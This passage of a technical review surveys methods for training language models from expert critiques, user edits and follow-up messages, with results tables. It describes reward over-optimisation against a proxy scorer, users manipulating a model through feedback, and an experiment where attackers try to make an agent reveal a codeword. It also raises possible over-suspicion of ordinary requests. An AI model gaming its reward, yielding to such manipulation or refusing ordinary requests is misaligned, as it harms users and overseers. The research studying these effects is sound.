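The "expert" in these experiments is a stronger language model that writes a detailed critique and gives a score out of 100. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy started from the same model as the policy. The more successful version of the procedure works as follows:

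1. Fine-tune the proxy on the expert's critiques of responses from the untrained policy.
2. Train the policy with GRPO on the proxy's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of what the policy now writes.
4. Fine-tune the proxy on these critiques and return to step 2.

A version that uses fewer resources puts a scoring guide based on the expert's critiques into the proxy's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. The table compares both versions with training directly on the expert's scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 scored responses and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Each cell gives the share of that gain the version achieved and how much less expert feedback it needed.

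| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no expert feedback for training | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guide in the prompt | up to 35%, about 50 times less | about 35%, about 30 times less |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times less | 100%, 10 times less |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times less | 100%, smaller saving |

These savings depend on renewing the proxy, because its agreement with the expert falls as the policy trains against it. Training reinforces responses with high proxy scores, including those the proxy has overrated, so the policy produces more overrated responses. Eventually the expert's score falls while the proxy's score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. With the original Qwen model as the proxy, over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps.

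New critiques show the proxy its latest mistakes, but they don't always restore its agreement with the expert. After 350 steps on the story task, proxies with updated prompts generally didn't regain their initial agreement, and the expert's score rose little after the first update. In some later rounds, the score fell even though agreement was still positive, so the formula for a small step doesn't guarantee improvement over a long run.

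The proxy's training data also mattered. Ye and Benton trained one proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as their largest set of critiques for the story task. Each update raised its agreement with the expert, but over-optimisation returned within 200 steps every time. A proxy that learned from the critiques without seeing the scores did as well as one that had both. These results count against learning from thumbs up and down, which contain even less information than a score out of 100. Written complaints are more promising, but one like "make it shorter" is much less detailed than a strong model's critique.

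A deployed service would have the advantage that every new rating already concerns what the current model writes, but over-optimisation would be harder to detect. For the prompt-based proxies, Ye and Benton checked progress every 50 steps with about 100 expert scores, whereas detecting a small change in approval takes thousands of user ratings. They also measured agreement by having the expert grade 16 responses to each of 50 or 60 tasks, which users would not do. They ran each method only once or twice, on two kinds of task.

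### The edit as a second response

A draft and its edited version share the same task and user, so task difficulty and user leniency affect both. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) uses such edits in a method called CoRLL. The model writes a draft $y$, the user edits it into $\bar y$, and the learner stores the preference $\bar y \succ y$. After collecting a batch of these pairs, typically 64, the learner takes a DPO step.

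This doesn't require the edited text to be perfect. Let $R$ be the user's true reward, which the learner never sees, and $y^*$ the best possible response. The quality of the feedback is the share $\alpha$ of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$R(x,\bar y) - R(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\big(R(x,y^*) - R(x,y)\big) - \xi.$$

If the draft is worth 4, the best response 10 and the edited text 5.5, the edit achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. The term $\xi$ allows for edits that fall short of this share or make the text worse.

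Tucker and colleagues prove a limit on the average regret:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(x_t,y_t^*) - R(x_t,y_t)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\bar\xi + \bar\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\bar\xi$ is the average shortfall of the edits and $\bar\Delta$ is the average loss from the learner ranking the draft and the edit wrongly. The proof relies on the learner showing the response it ranks highest. If the user improves on that response, the learner had ranked the improved version too low, so the gain from the edit equals the learner's ranking loss. The distance to the best response is at most $1/\alpha$ times the sum of that gain and the shortfall. If $\bar\xi = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the average regret can still be as high as 0.4 after the ranking loss has shrunk to zero, because more training does not reduce the shortfall of the edits.

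In the experiments, an expert model played the user. In one version, it rewrote only the end of the draft, and changing the last five tokens of a summary was enough to improve the learner. In another, it wrote five new responses and returned the first one that was better than the draft. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback won 67% of summary comparisons against its untrained version, compared with 56% after training on error-free comparisons between two of its own responses. The expert's text contained things the learner would rarely have written itself, which is probably why the learner improved more.

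Tucker and colleagues also let the simulated user make mistakes. Late in training, more than 35% of the edits to summaries and more than 45% of those to an assistant's replies made the text worse, yet the final win rates hardly changed. But these mistakes were mild, because when none of the expert's five responses beat the draft, the simulator returned the best of them, which was often only slightly worse. They differ in kind from the mistakes of a person who consistently deletes correct warnings because they look untidy.

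### Describing the preference behind an edit

An assistant can also learn from an edit without any change to its weights. In their PRELUDE framework, Gao and colleagues assume that a user's edits reflect a hidden preference, which may differ between kinds of text. Their algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe that preference in words, for example "bullet points, brief". For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from similar earlier tasks and uses them to write the draft. The user can read and correct these descriptions, which isn't possible with a change to the weights.

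CIPHER did better than the alternatives on summaries and emails, but GPT-4 played the user and edited from a written list of preferences. A short description of those preferences could therefore explain every edit, and CIPHER is designed to infer such descriptions. Real users may also edit for other reasons, such as to correct a fact.

### Three signals in one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit contains three kinds of feedback. The learner can imitate the edited text, train on a preference for it over the draft, as CoRLL does, or treat the edit distance as a cost and learn to predict which drafts will need little editing.

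Their theory assumes that users move towards better text in a regular way. If $q(y' \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

If one text is three times as likely as another under the ideal policy, the user is thus three times as likely to edit the second into the first as the first into the second. From this, Misra and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO on edits. They also assume that the user produces the best response in a single edit with probability at least $\gamma$. The distribution of edited texts is then at most $1-\gamma$ times as far from the ideal as the distribution of drafts. At most a fifth of the distance remains when $\gamma = 0.8$, but up to nine tenths can remain when $\gamma = 0.1$.

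Each way of using the edit has a different weakness. Imitation can preserve the gap between the edited response and the best one, even with unlimited data. Preference learning avoids this, but it needs pairs that cover the kinds of response the trained model might give. Learning from the edit's cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the original drafts already resemble good responses.

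Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning, but not learning a cost model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and another language model edited them according to hidden preferences. A "strong" user applied all the preferences in each edit, while a "weak" user applied only some. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, the Llama model handled 200 new tasks, always with the strong user. The table shows the average edit distance relative to draft length, so lower is better.

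| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation helped a lot with complete edits and hardly at all with partial ones, which fits the problem the theory predicts. Preference learning worked better than imitation with partial edits, but with complete edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. In early trials, its models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Combining the two losses gave much better summaries, though it did worse than preference learning alone on emails from the weak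 user.

The last row uses the one-feedback setting directly. During the 200 new tasks, a bandit algorithm chose which trained model would write each draft. It picked the one with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the total edit cost of that model so far, $N$ the number of drafts it has written, $t$ the number of the current task and $c$ a constant. The subtracted term favours models that have had few chances. This guards against choosing the wrong method in advance, at the price of some drafts from worse models. Its largest gap to the best method in any column was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined loss, which is practically a tie.

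Real edits are probably less regular than these. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies edits to clinical documentation, warns against treating every clinician's edit as the correct answer. It also notes that the edits in Gao and colleagues' experiments, from which Misra and colleagues took their tasks, were not based on how people really edit. Edit cost can also miss failures. In Misra and colleagues' protocol, a draft that the user leaves unchanged has an edit cost of zero, so a user who gives up on a draft and writes the email from scratch elsewhere would look completely satisfied.

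## Learning from the user's next message

When a support agent refunds the wrong account, a thumbs-down counts against every step it took. If the customer instead writes "that went to my old account", the message identifies the step that failed and implies what the agent should have done. In principle, the learner can then locate the mistake without a second attempt or a value model. But the message doesn't include a numeric reward, so the learner needs another way to turn it into an update.

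### How much a sentence can save

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* calculates how much easier a puzzle can become with different kinds of feedback. The learner must find a hidden sequence of $L$ reasoning steps, choosing each step from $n$ options. The table shows how the difficulty grows under four kinds of feedback, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | With 5 steps and 10 options |
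|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | $n^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $nL$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

If the learner is told only whether all five steps are right, it may have to try every combination. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can get the first step right in at most ten tries, then the second, and so on. The paper's measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier attempts.

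The exponential saving comes from feedback that splits the problem into steps. A sentence that only reports failure has no advantage over a score. The paper also proves more generally that text is never harder to learn from than rewards by this measure, as long as the text distinguishes between any two explanations that predict different rewards.

The paper's learning guarantee has further conditions. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses $\eta$, which are descriptions of the problem such as "this user likes recent fantasy films". The set must include the true description $\eta^*$, and the learner must be able to work out from each description how good any action would be. It also needs a verifier, a function $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the feedback $o$ on an action $a$. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, so that the true hypothesis fits best on average:

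$$\eta^* \in \arg\min_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta)\big] \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Under these conditions, an algorithm called HELiX learns by discarding hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action. Otherwise, it acts on the most optimistic hypothesis. Its total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier measures squared errors, halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds.

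A practical version of HELiX, in which a language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions, beat ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. In both games, the learner gets many turns on the same hidden board. A deployed assistant gets only one reaction per task, so a hypothesis helps only if it describes something that recurs across tasks, such as a user's taste. Real users can also violate the unbiasedness condition. If they consistently reject a correct answer, HELiX may discard the true hypothesis.

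### Recomputing the probabilities of an old response

Kleine Buening and colleagues use follow-up messages to change the weights. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a model can often repair its answer once the complaint is in its prompt. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a task $x$ with a response $y$, and the user replies with a message $o$.
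2. The training software adds $o$ to the original prompt, as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recomputes the probability of each token in the old one.
4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

Let $p_i$ be the original probability of the $i$-th token and $q_i$ its probability with the message in the prompt. The token's advantage is the logarithm of their ratio:

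$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a user asked for YES or NO and got a sentence beginning with "YES". The model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5, but gives it 0.1 when the user's complaint is added to the prompt. The comma's advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its advantage is $+0.12$. The update therefore barely changes the probability of "YES" and lowers the probability of the rest of the sentence. The method needs no separate baseline, because the model's original probability for each token serves as one.

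Training can also compare the probabilities of all the tokens that the model might have written at each position. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The bar means that training treats the distribution with the message as a fixed target, or teacher. If the only options after "YES" are a comma and stopping, the probabilities might change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) \approx 0.51$. Training reduces it by moving the original probabilities towards the new ones, so the model learns to stop after "YES" before anyone complains. For responses that the current model wrote, the advantages $A_i$ of the written tokens give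 the same gradient on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this simpler version.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO for tasks with automatic checks. The model makes several attempts at each question. The teacher's prompt can include an error message and, if another attempt at the same question succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution. On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The checker in those tests returned only a score, so the successful attempts were the only text to learn from. On programming problems with error messages, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, though the teacher could also see a successful attempt when there was one.

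A deployed assistant has no other attempts at the task, so neither comparison shows what SDPO can learn from a user's message alone. Fallah and colleagues have run SDPO on a stream of tasks, as have Mirtaheri and colleagues, who got mixed results.

### Does the log-ratio measure what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an idealised argument that it does. They assume that the user prefers to send messages with a high hidden reward $r(x,y,o)$:

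$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}.$$

They also assume that the model uses the message as Bayes' rule would. A response's new probability is then proportional to its original probability times the chance that the user would send this message after it. The log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of its tokens' advantages. Under both assumptions, its average over the messages the user might send is

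$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\sum_i A_i\Big] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the user's expected reward and $Z(x,y)$ is a normalising term. On this reading, SDPO implicitly maximises the user's reward.

However, $Z$ depends on the response, so it can't be treated as a constant. If a response is worth 3 points more to the user, whatever they write next, $r(x,y)$ and $\log Z(x,y)$ both rise by 3, and the right side doesn't change. The remaining quantity measures how distinctive the user's reaction is. For example, suppose an assistant gives a good and a bad response equally often, and users write "thanks" 90% of the time after the good one and "wrong" 90% of the time after the bad one. Both responses then have the same average log-ratio, $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$.

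Under the assumption about Bayes' rule, a learner would also reinforce the responses people complained about. In this example, the message "wrong" is evidence that the assistant gave the bad response, so it raises that response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. SDPO can avoid this because its prompt presents the message as guidance for a better answer, not as evidence about what the assistant wrote. The method works only if models depart from the assumption, so the support for it comes from experiments.

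### Training on logged conversations

In their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used SDPO to train four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 responses with a follow-up message. The table shows scores before and after training. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score is a length-corrected win rate in comparisons judged by another model. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 are mostly about mathematics and code.

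| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

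The model with the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, did worse on hard prompts. Most of the other changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a single score near 84% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than any of the four IFEval gains. All four scores rose, which is mildly encouraging. The researchers chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, so that model's results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

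GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged responses, so the data were off-policy. SDPO adjusted the probabilities of tokens that the trained models might never have written. Correcting for this would require the original models' probabilities, which the logs don't contain. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged responses, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so imitation doesn't explain the gains.

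Training on WildFeedback, which keeps only about 3% of WildChat's conversations, worked better than training on random WildChat conversations. With WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B's score rose by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 points on hard prompts. With 14,000 random conversations, its score rose by only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and fell slightly, by 0.6 points, on hard prompts.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

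Adapting to one person should be easier than improving for everyone, because the same complaint recurs. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarise posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. The trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, or about three updates, and in over 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model's summaries changed to match.

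In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, such as a dislike of emojis and of filler praise, without losing the earlier ones. Each preference had 500 interactions. But in both tests, the language model that simulated the user also judged the results, so the assistant may have learned that model's interpretation of the preference. The simulated user also had a fixed profile to express, whereas most real messages contain no clear opinion of the previous response.

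*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts up to two signals from each reaction. A judge model votes several times on whether the reaction shows that the previous action was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes a score. The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. For example, "Thanks, looks good" yields a score but no hint. Training combines a policy gradient based on the scores with self-distillation based on the hints.

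The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Qwen3-32B played a student who wanted homework without signs of AI writing, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The user's opening message never mentioned these wishes. The table shows how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet them three times in a row.

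| Method | One model for all three users | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, an external memory | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, an external memory | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than scores, but learning from hints alone was much slower, probably because so few messages contain one. For a single user, changing the weights was practically no faster than storing notes in an external memory. The users' wishes were also very simple. For example, grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long.

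Several details of the self-distillation made a large difference. Wang and colleagues limit the log-ratios to between −1 and +1 because some are extreme. This would turn the −1.61 in the earlier example into −1. They also compare the model's four most likely tokens at each position. Comparing only the token the model had written made the combined method take 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used only the written token, yet their model adapted within 50 interactions, so the size of the slowdown must depend on the rest of the set-up.

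The choice of hint mattered too. The standard version considers several candidate hints and picks the one whose predictions overlap most with the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, this took 12.5 sessions. A randomly chosen hint took 16.1, no better than the 15.8 for scores alone.

### Writing a better response

The user's message can also help the model write the second response that a preference method needs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, the model rewrites a criticised response using a prompt that includes the user's follow-up message. The prompt also contains a short description of the user, which a language model writes from earlier conversations. DPO training then favours the rewrite over the original.

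A rewrite of this kind resembles a user's edit, but the model wrote it and the user never saw it, so it may well be worse than the original. RLHI therefore uses a reward model to discard rewrites that score below the original, and also filters for overall quality.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat requests raised its win rate against the original ChatGPT responses from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by OpenAI's o3. Ten people each compared the trained and untrained models on 50 responses. They preferred the trained model 72.6% of the time when it also had a description of the user.

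Much of this improvement doesn't depend on the complaints. When the model wrote its replacements from scratch, without seeing the old response or the user's complaint, the win rate still reached 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the version with feedback scored 35.2, barely above the 34.7 of the version without it. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that complaints don't reliably produce better training examples for other people's requests.

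By contrast, most of RLHI's gain depended on the filters. It raised the win rate by 23.4 points with them and by only 2.5 without them. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy data, including harmful feedback and messages that contradict the user's earlier request. Relying on the filters also means that the reward model determines much of what the assistant learns, so part of the improvement may reflect what the reward model scores highly more than what users want.

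To avoid training on GPT's writing, the researchers replaced the assistant's side of each conversation with text from Llama but kept the users' messages. This added some noise, because a complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not apply to Llama's.

RLHI also improved accuracy with feedback that located mistakes without correcting them. The researchers simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems. After training, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The second row of the puzzle table shows the same kind of feedback, though here the simulated users knew from human annotations which step was wrong.

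### Different updates for different feedback

SDPO and RLHI use the follow-up as a whole, but its parts may need different treatment. A user might correct a date, ask for a cooking analogy and request a poem, all in one message. The correction should affect every future answer. The analogy suits this user and perhaps a few others, and the request for a poem is unrelated to the previous response.

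*Different Feedback, Different Updates* therefore splits each message into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original task. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needs, such as the right date. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as the analogy. Anything unrelated, vague or contradictory is "Null". Of the parts that Qwen3-8B extracted from real messages, 19% were Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By this count, a method that learns equally from every part mostly learns things that shouldn't become the model's default behavior.

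The paper's method, SLIFT, adds two adapters (small sets of extra weights) to a frozen model. The first learns from the Fix parts through self-distillation and writes a draft. The second checks the draft without seeing any feedback, and either leaves it alone or describes a missing refinement. If it describes one, the first adapter revises the draft. The user sees only the final version, so the method still fits the setting of one piece of feedback per task.

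On MemoryBench, which simulates user feedback, SLIFT improved the average score more than plain SDPO did:

| Model | Untrained | SDPO | Fix parts only | SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
| Ministral3-14B | 49.8 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

The researchers also trained the models on 15,000 real feedback messages from Peng and colleagues' dataset. For Ministral3-14B, SLIFT raised IFEval by 3.8 points and AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5, and barely changed MMLU-Pro. When they dropped the second adapter and trained the first on both the Fix and Spec parts, IFEval was 2.1 points lower than with full SLIFT. The second adapter also needs training examples of good drafts to learn when to leave a draft alone. Without them, it lowered IFEval to 57.6%, compared with 65.9% for the untrained model.

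SLIFT's experiments also show how unrealistic simulated feedback can be. A language model checked whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it diagnosed a problem. The feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones, or 96.7% and 54.0% after the researchers matched the kinds of task. Even the real figure is probably too high for ordinary follow-ups, because the dataset consists of messages that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. SDPO and OpenClaw-RL may therefore personalise models considerably more slowly with real users.

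### Messages that mislead

SDPO handles irrelevant messages fairly well. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The second question barely changes the model's probabilities for the email, so the advantages are close to zero. Some unrelated messages produce small positive advantages, which slightly reinforce the earlier response even though the user expressed no approval. Because new requests are common in real logs, these small errors could add up.

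A relevant but wrong message is more dangerous. SDPO doesn't check feedback against the facts, so if a user insists that a correct answer is mistaken, and the model gives way when the message is in its prompt, SDPO will penalise the correct tokens. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't tell honest feedback from manipulation, so users could steer the model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They suggest including principles for interpreting feedback in the prompt, but they don't test this.

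Even a correct message can do harm if it doesn't match the structure of the response. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with one attempt per question in each batch. The teacher received a complete reference solution in one condition and, in the other, a critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones.

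The reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, even in correct answers, because it used different wording and a different approach. The critique mostly penalised tokens around the error. Average accuracy reached 35.8% with the critique and 30.6% with the reference solution, a difference of 19 correct answers out of 360. This is weak evidence that the critique leads to better accuracy, because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on those same problems.

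The token probabilities are more informative, and they suggest that SDPO may learn poorly from ordinary feedback. When the critique stated that a step was correct but didn't repeat it, the correct tokens again got negative advantages. Users rarely repeat the parts they liked. A user who pastes in their own finished version gives the model something like the reference solution, and SDPO might then suppress good passages just because the user phrased them differently.

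A model may also make little use of accurate feedback. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the teacher the result of each action improved agents only modestly. Guo, Liu and colleagues added a second objective, training the model to predict the feedback from the history and its own action. With Qwen3-8B, their method beat SDPO by 6.4 points on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and by 10.7 points on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several apps.

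The same idea could apply to a user's next message, since an assistant that can predict a complaint might avoid causing it. However, the feedback in these experiments included the output of tools and programs, which is probably more predictable than what people write. The τ-bench score also counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, whereas a customer would see only one attempt.

### Collapse over repeated cycles

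An assistant that learns from its users will go through self-distillation repeatedly. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind RLHI, tested three cycles of this. In each cycle, an agent attempted each sampled task once and summarised what it had learned. It then trained to act the same way without the summary as it would with it. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld household tasks unlike those used in training. The untrained model succeeded at 57.0%. OEL (online experiential learning) is another self-distillation method.

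| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

SDPO and OEL both helped at first but ended up worse than no training. Across two model sizes and three sets of tasks, OEL finished below its first-cycle score in all six cases, and SDPO did so in five.

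The researchers trace the collapse partly to the teacher. After each cycle, the trained model becomes the next teacher, and both roles share the same weights. Training the model to act without the summaries can damage its ability to use them, which makes it a worse teacher for the next cycle. When the researchers gave successive versions of the model the same tasks and summaries, success with the summaries fell too.

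ReSAIL's two main changes are to distil only the 5% of steps at which the summary changes the teacher's predictions most, and to penalise changes in how the model behaves when it has the summary. In tests with OEL and the smaller Qwen3-4B, selecting steps raised first-cycle success from 47.1% to 61.5%, but by the third cycle success had fallen to 37.8%. With both changes, plus an adjustment that gives each attempt equal weight, success rose from 57.3% to 67.2% over the three cycles. Penalising changes in how the model behaves *without* the summary instead worked almost as well, at 65.9%, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the model close to its previous version. Hübotter and colleagues similarly stabilise SDPO with a teacher that follows the student slowly or stays partly tied to the original model.

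Kleine Buening and colleagues saw no such collapse after roughly 3,000 updates on logged conversations. But the logged responses were fixed, so a mistake the model learned couldn't affect later data. Deployment is closer to the *ReSAIL* experiments, because the assistant's own responses determine what users complain about next. The longest online test by Kleine Buening and colleagues had 1,500 interactions, or about 47 updates, while the agents in *ReSAIL* went through 90 updates.

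## Experiments on streams of tasks

In a simulated deployment, the assistant's own responses become its training data, as they would with real users, but the experimenter also knows which responses were right. Two simulations from 2026 gave conflicting results. Fallah and colleagues nearly tripled an agent's success rate by changing its weights, while putting past feedback in its prompt didn't help. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that an agent improved far more when they put its past attempts in its prompt than when they changed its weights. The results differ partly because of how many attempts the agent gets at each task and what kind of feedback it receives.

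### One conversation per scenario

The experiment by Fallah and colleagues most closely matches the one-feedback setting. The agent, Qwen3-8B, has to follow a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The prompt contains several rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always writing in formal English. Another language model plays a hostile user who tries to make the agent break a rule. This attacker sends up to three messages, learns the outcome after each one, and stops as soon as it succeeds. A program checks every response against the rules.

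The untrained agent withstood the attacker in 54.3% of scenarios when the attacker could send one message, 27.2% with three messages, and 16.1% with five. The main experiment used three. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, learning as it went. It had one conversation per scenario and could not restart it, but it could write up to three responses under the same rules. This is more like a user following up twice than like GRPO's parallel attempts.

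The reaction is less realistic, because it comes from the checking program, which grades every response, rather than from the hostile user. The closest real equivalent is a company that runs an automatic compliance check on everything its agent writes.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over nine runs. "Later blocks" are blocks that the agent had not yet trained on.

| Method | Later blocks | All blocks, at the end | Forgetting |
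|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 | – |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

Results on the later blocks better indicate how a method would perform in deployment, because the final figures include scenarios from training. On those blocks, REINFORCE++ and PPO gained about 10 points over the untrained agent, and SDPO gained 34.

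REINFORCE++ and PPO received only a pass or a fail, while SDPO, which compares the model's token probabilities with and without feedback in the prompt, also received a text. After a failure, this text explained that the user's message had been an attack and that the system instructions take absolute priority. Only a quotation of the agent's response varied, so the text didn't identify the broken rule. The advice was good in all 100 scenarios because every user was an attacker. Since most real users aren't, an agent trained this way might become suspicious of ordinary requests. Fallah and colleagues didn't test for this, because they measured only resistance to attacks.

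### How replay works

A hundred conversations of at most three responses each give the learner no more than 300 responses. Fallah and colleagues get more out of them through experience replay, an old technique in reinforcement learning that reuses stored attempts:

1. After each conversation, the system puts the agent's responses and their rewards into a buffer.
2. Once the buffer holds at least 32 responses, the trainer draws 32 at random and uses them to update a small adapter.
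3. The server loads the new adapter, so the next user talks to the updated agent.
4. The system deletes responses that have stayed in the buffer for more than a set number of updates.

Serving and training ran in parallel on separate processors. A conversation took 30 to 60 seconds and an update took 5 to 10, so learning hardly slowed the service down.

If the buffer holds 64 responses, each update uses half of them, and a response that stays for 25 updates gets used about 12 times. The age limit made a large difference to final success:

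| Age limit, in updates | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| 25 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| 50 | collapsed | 75.2 |

Old responses are risky because the policy gradient assumes that the current model wrote them. To correct for this, the trainer uses each token's importance ratio $\rho$, its new probability divided by its old one. For a token with advantage $A$, training then tries to increase

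$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range.

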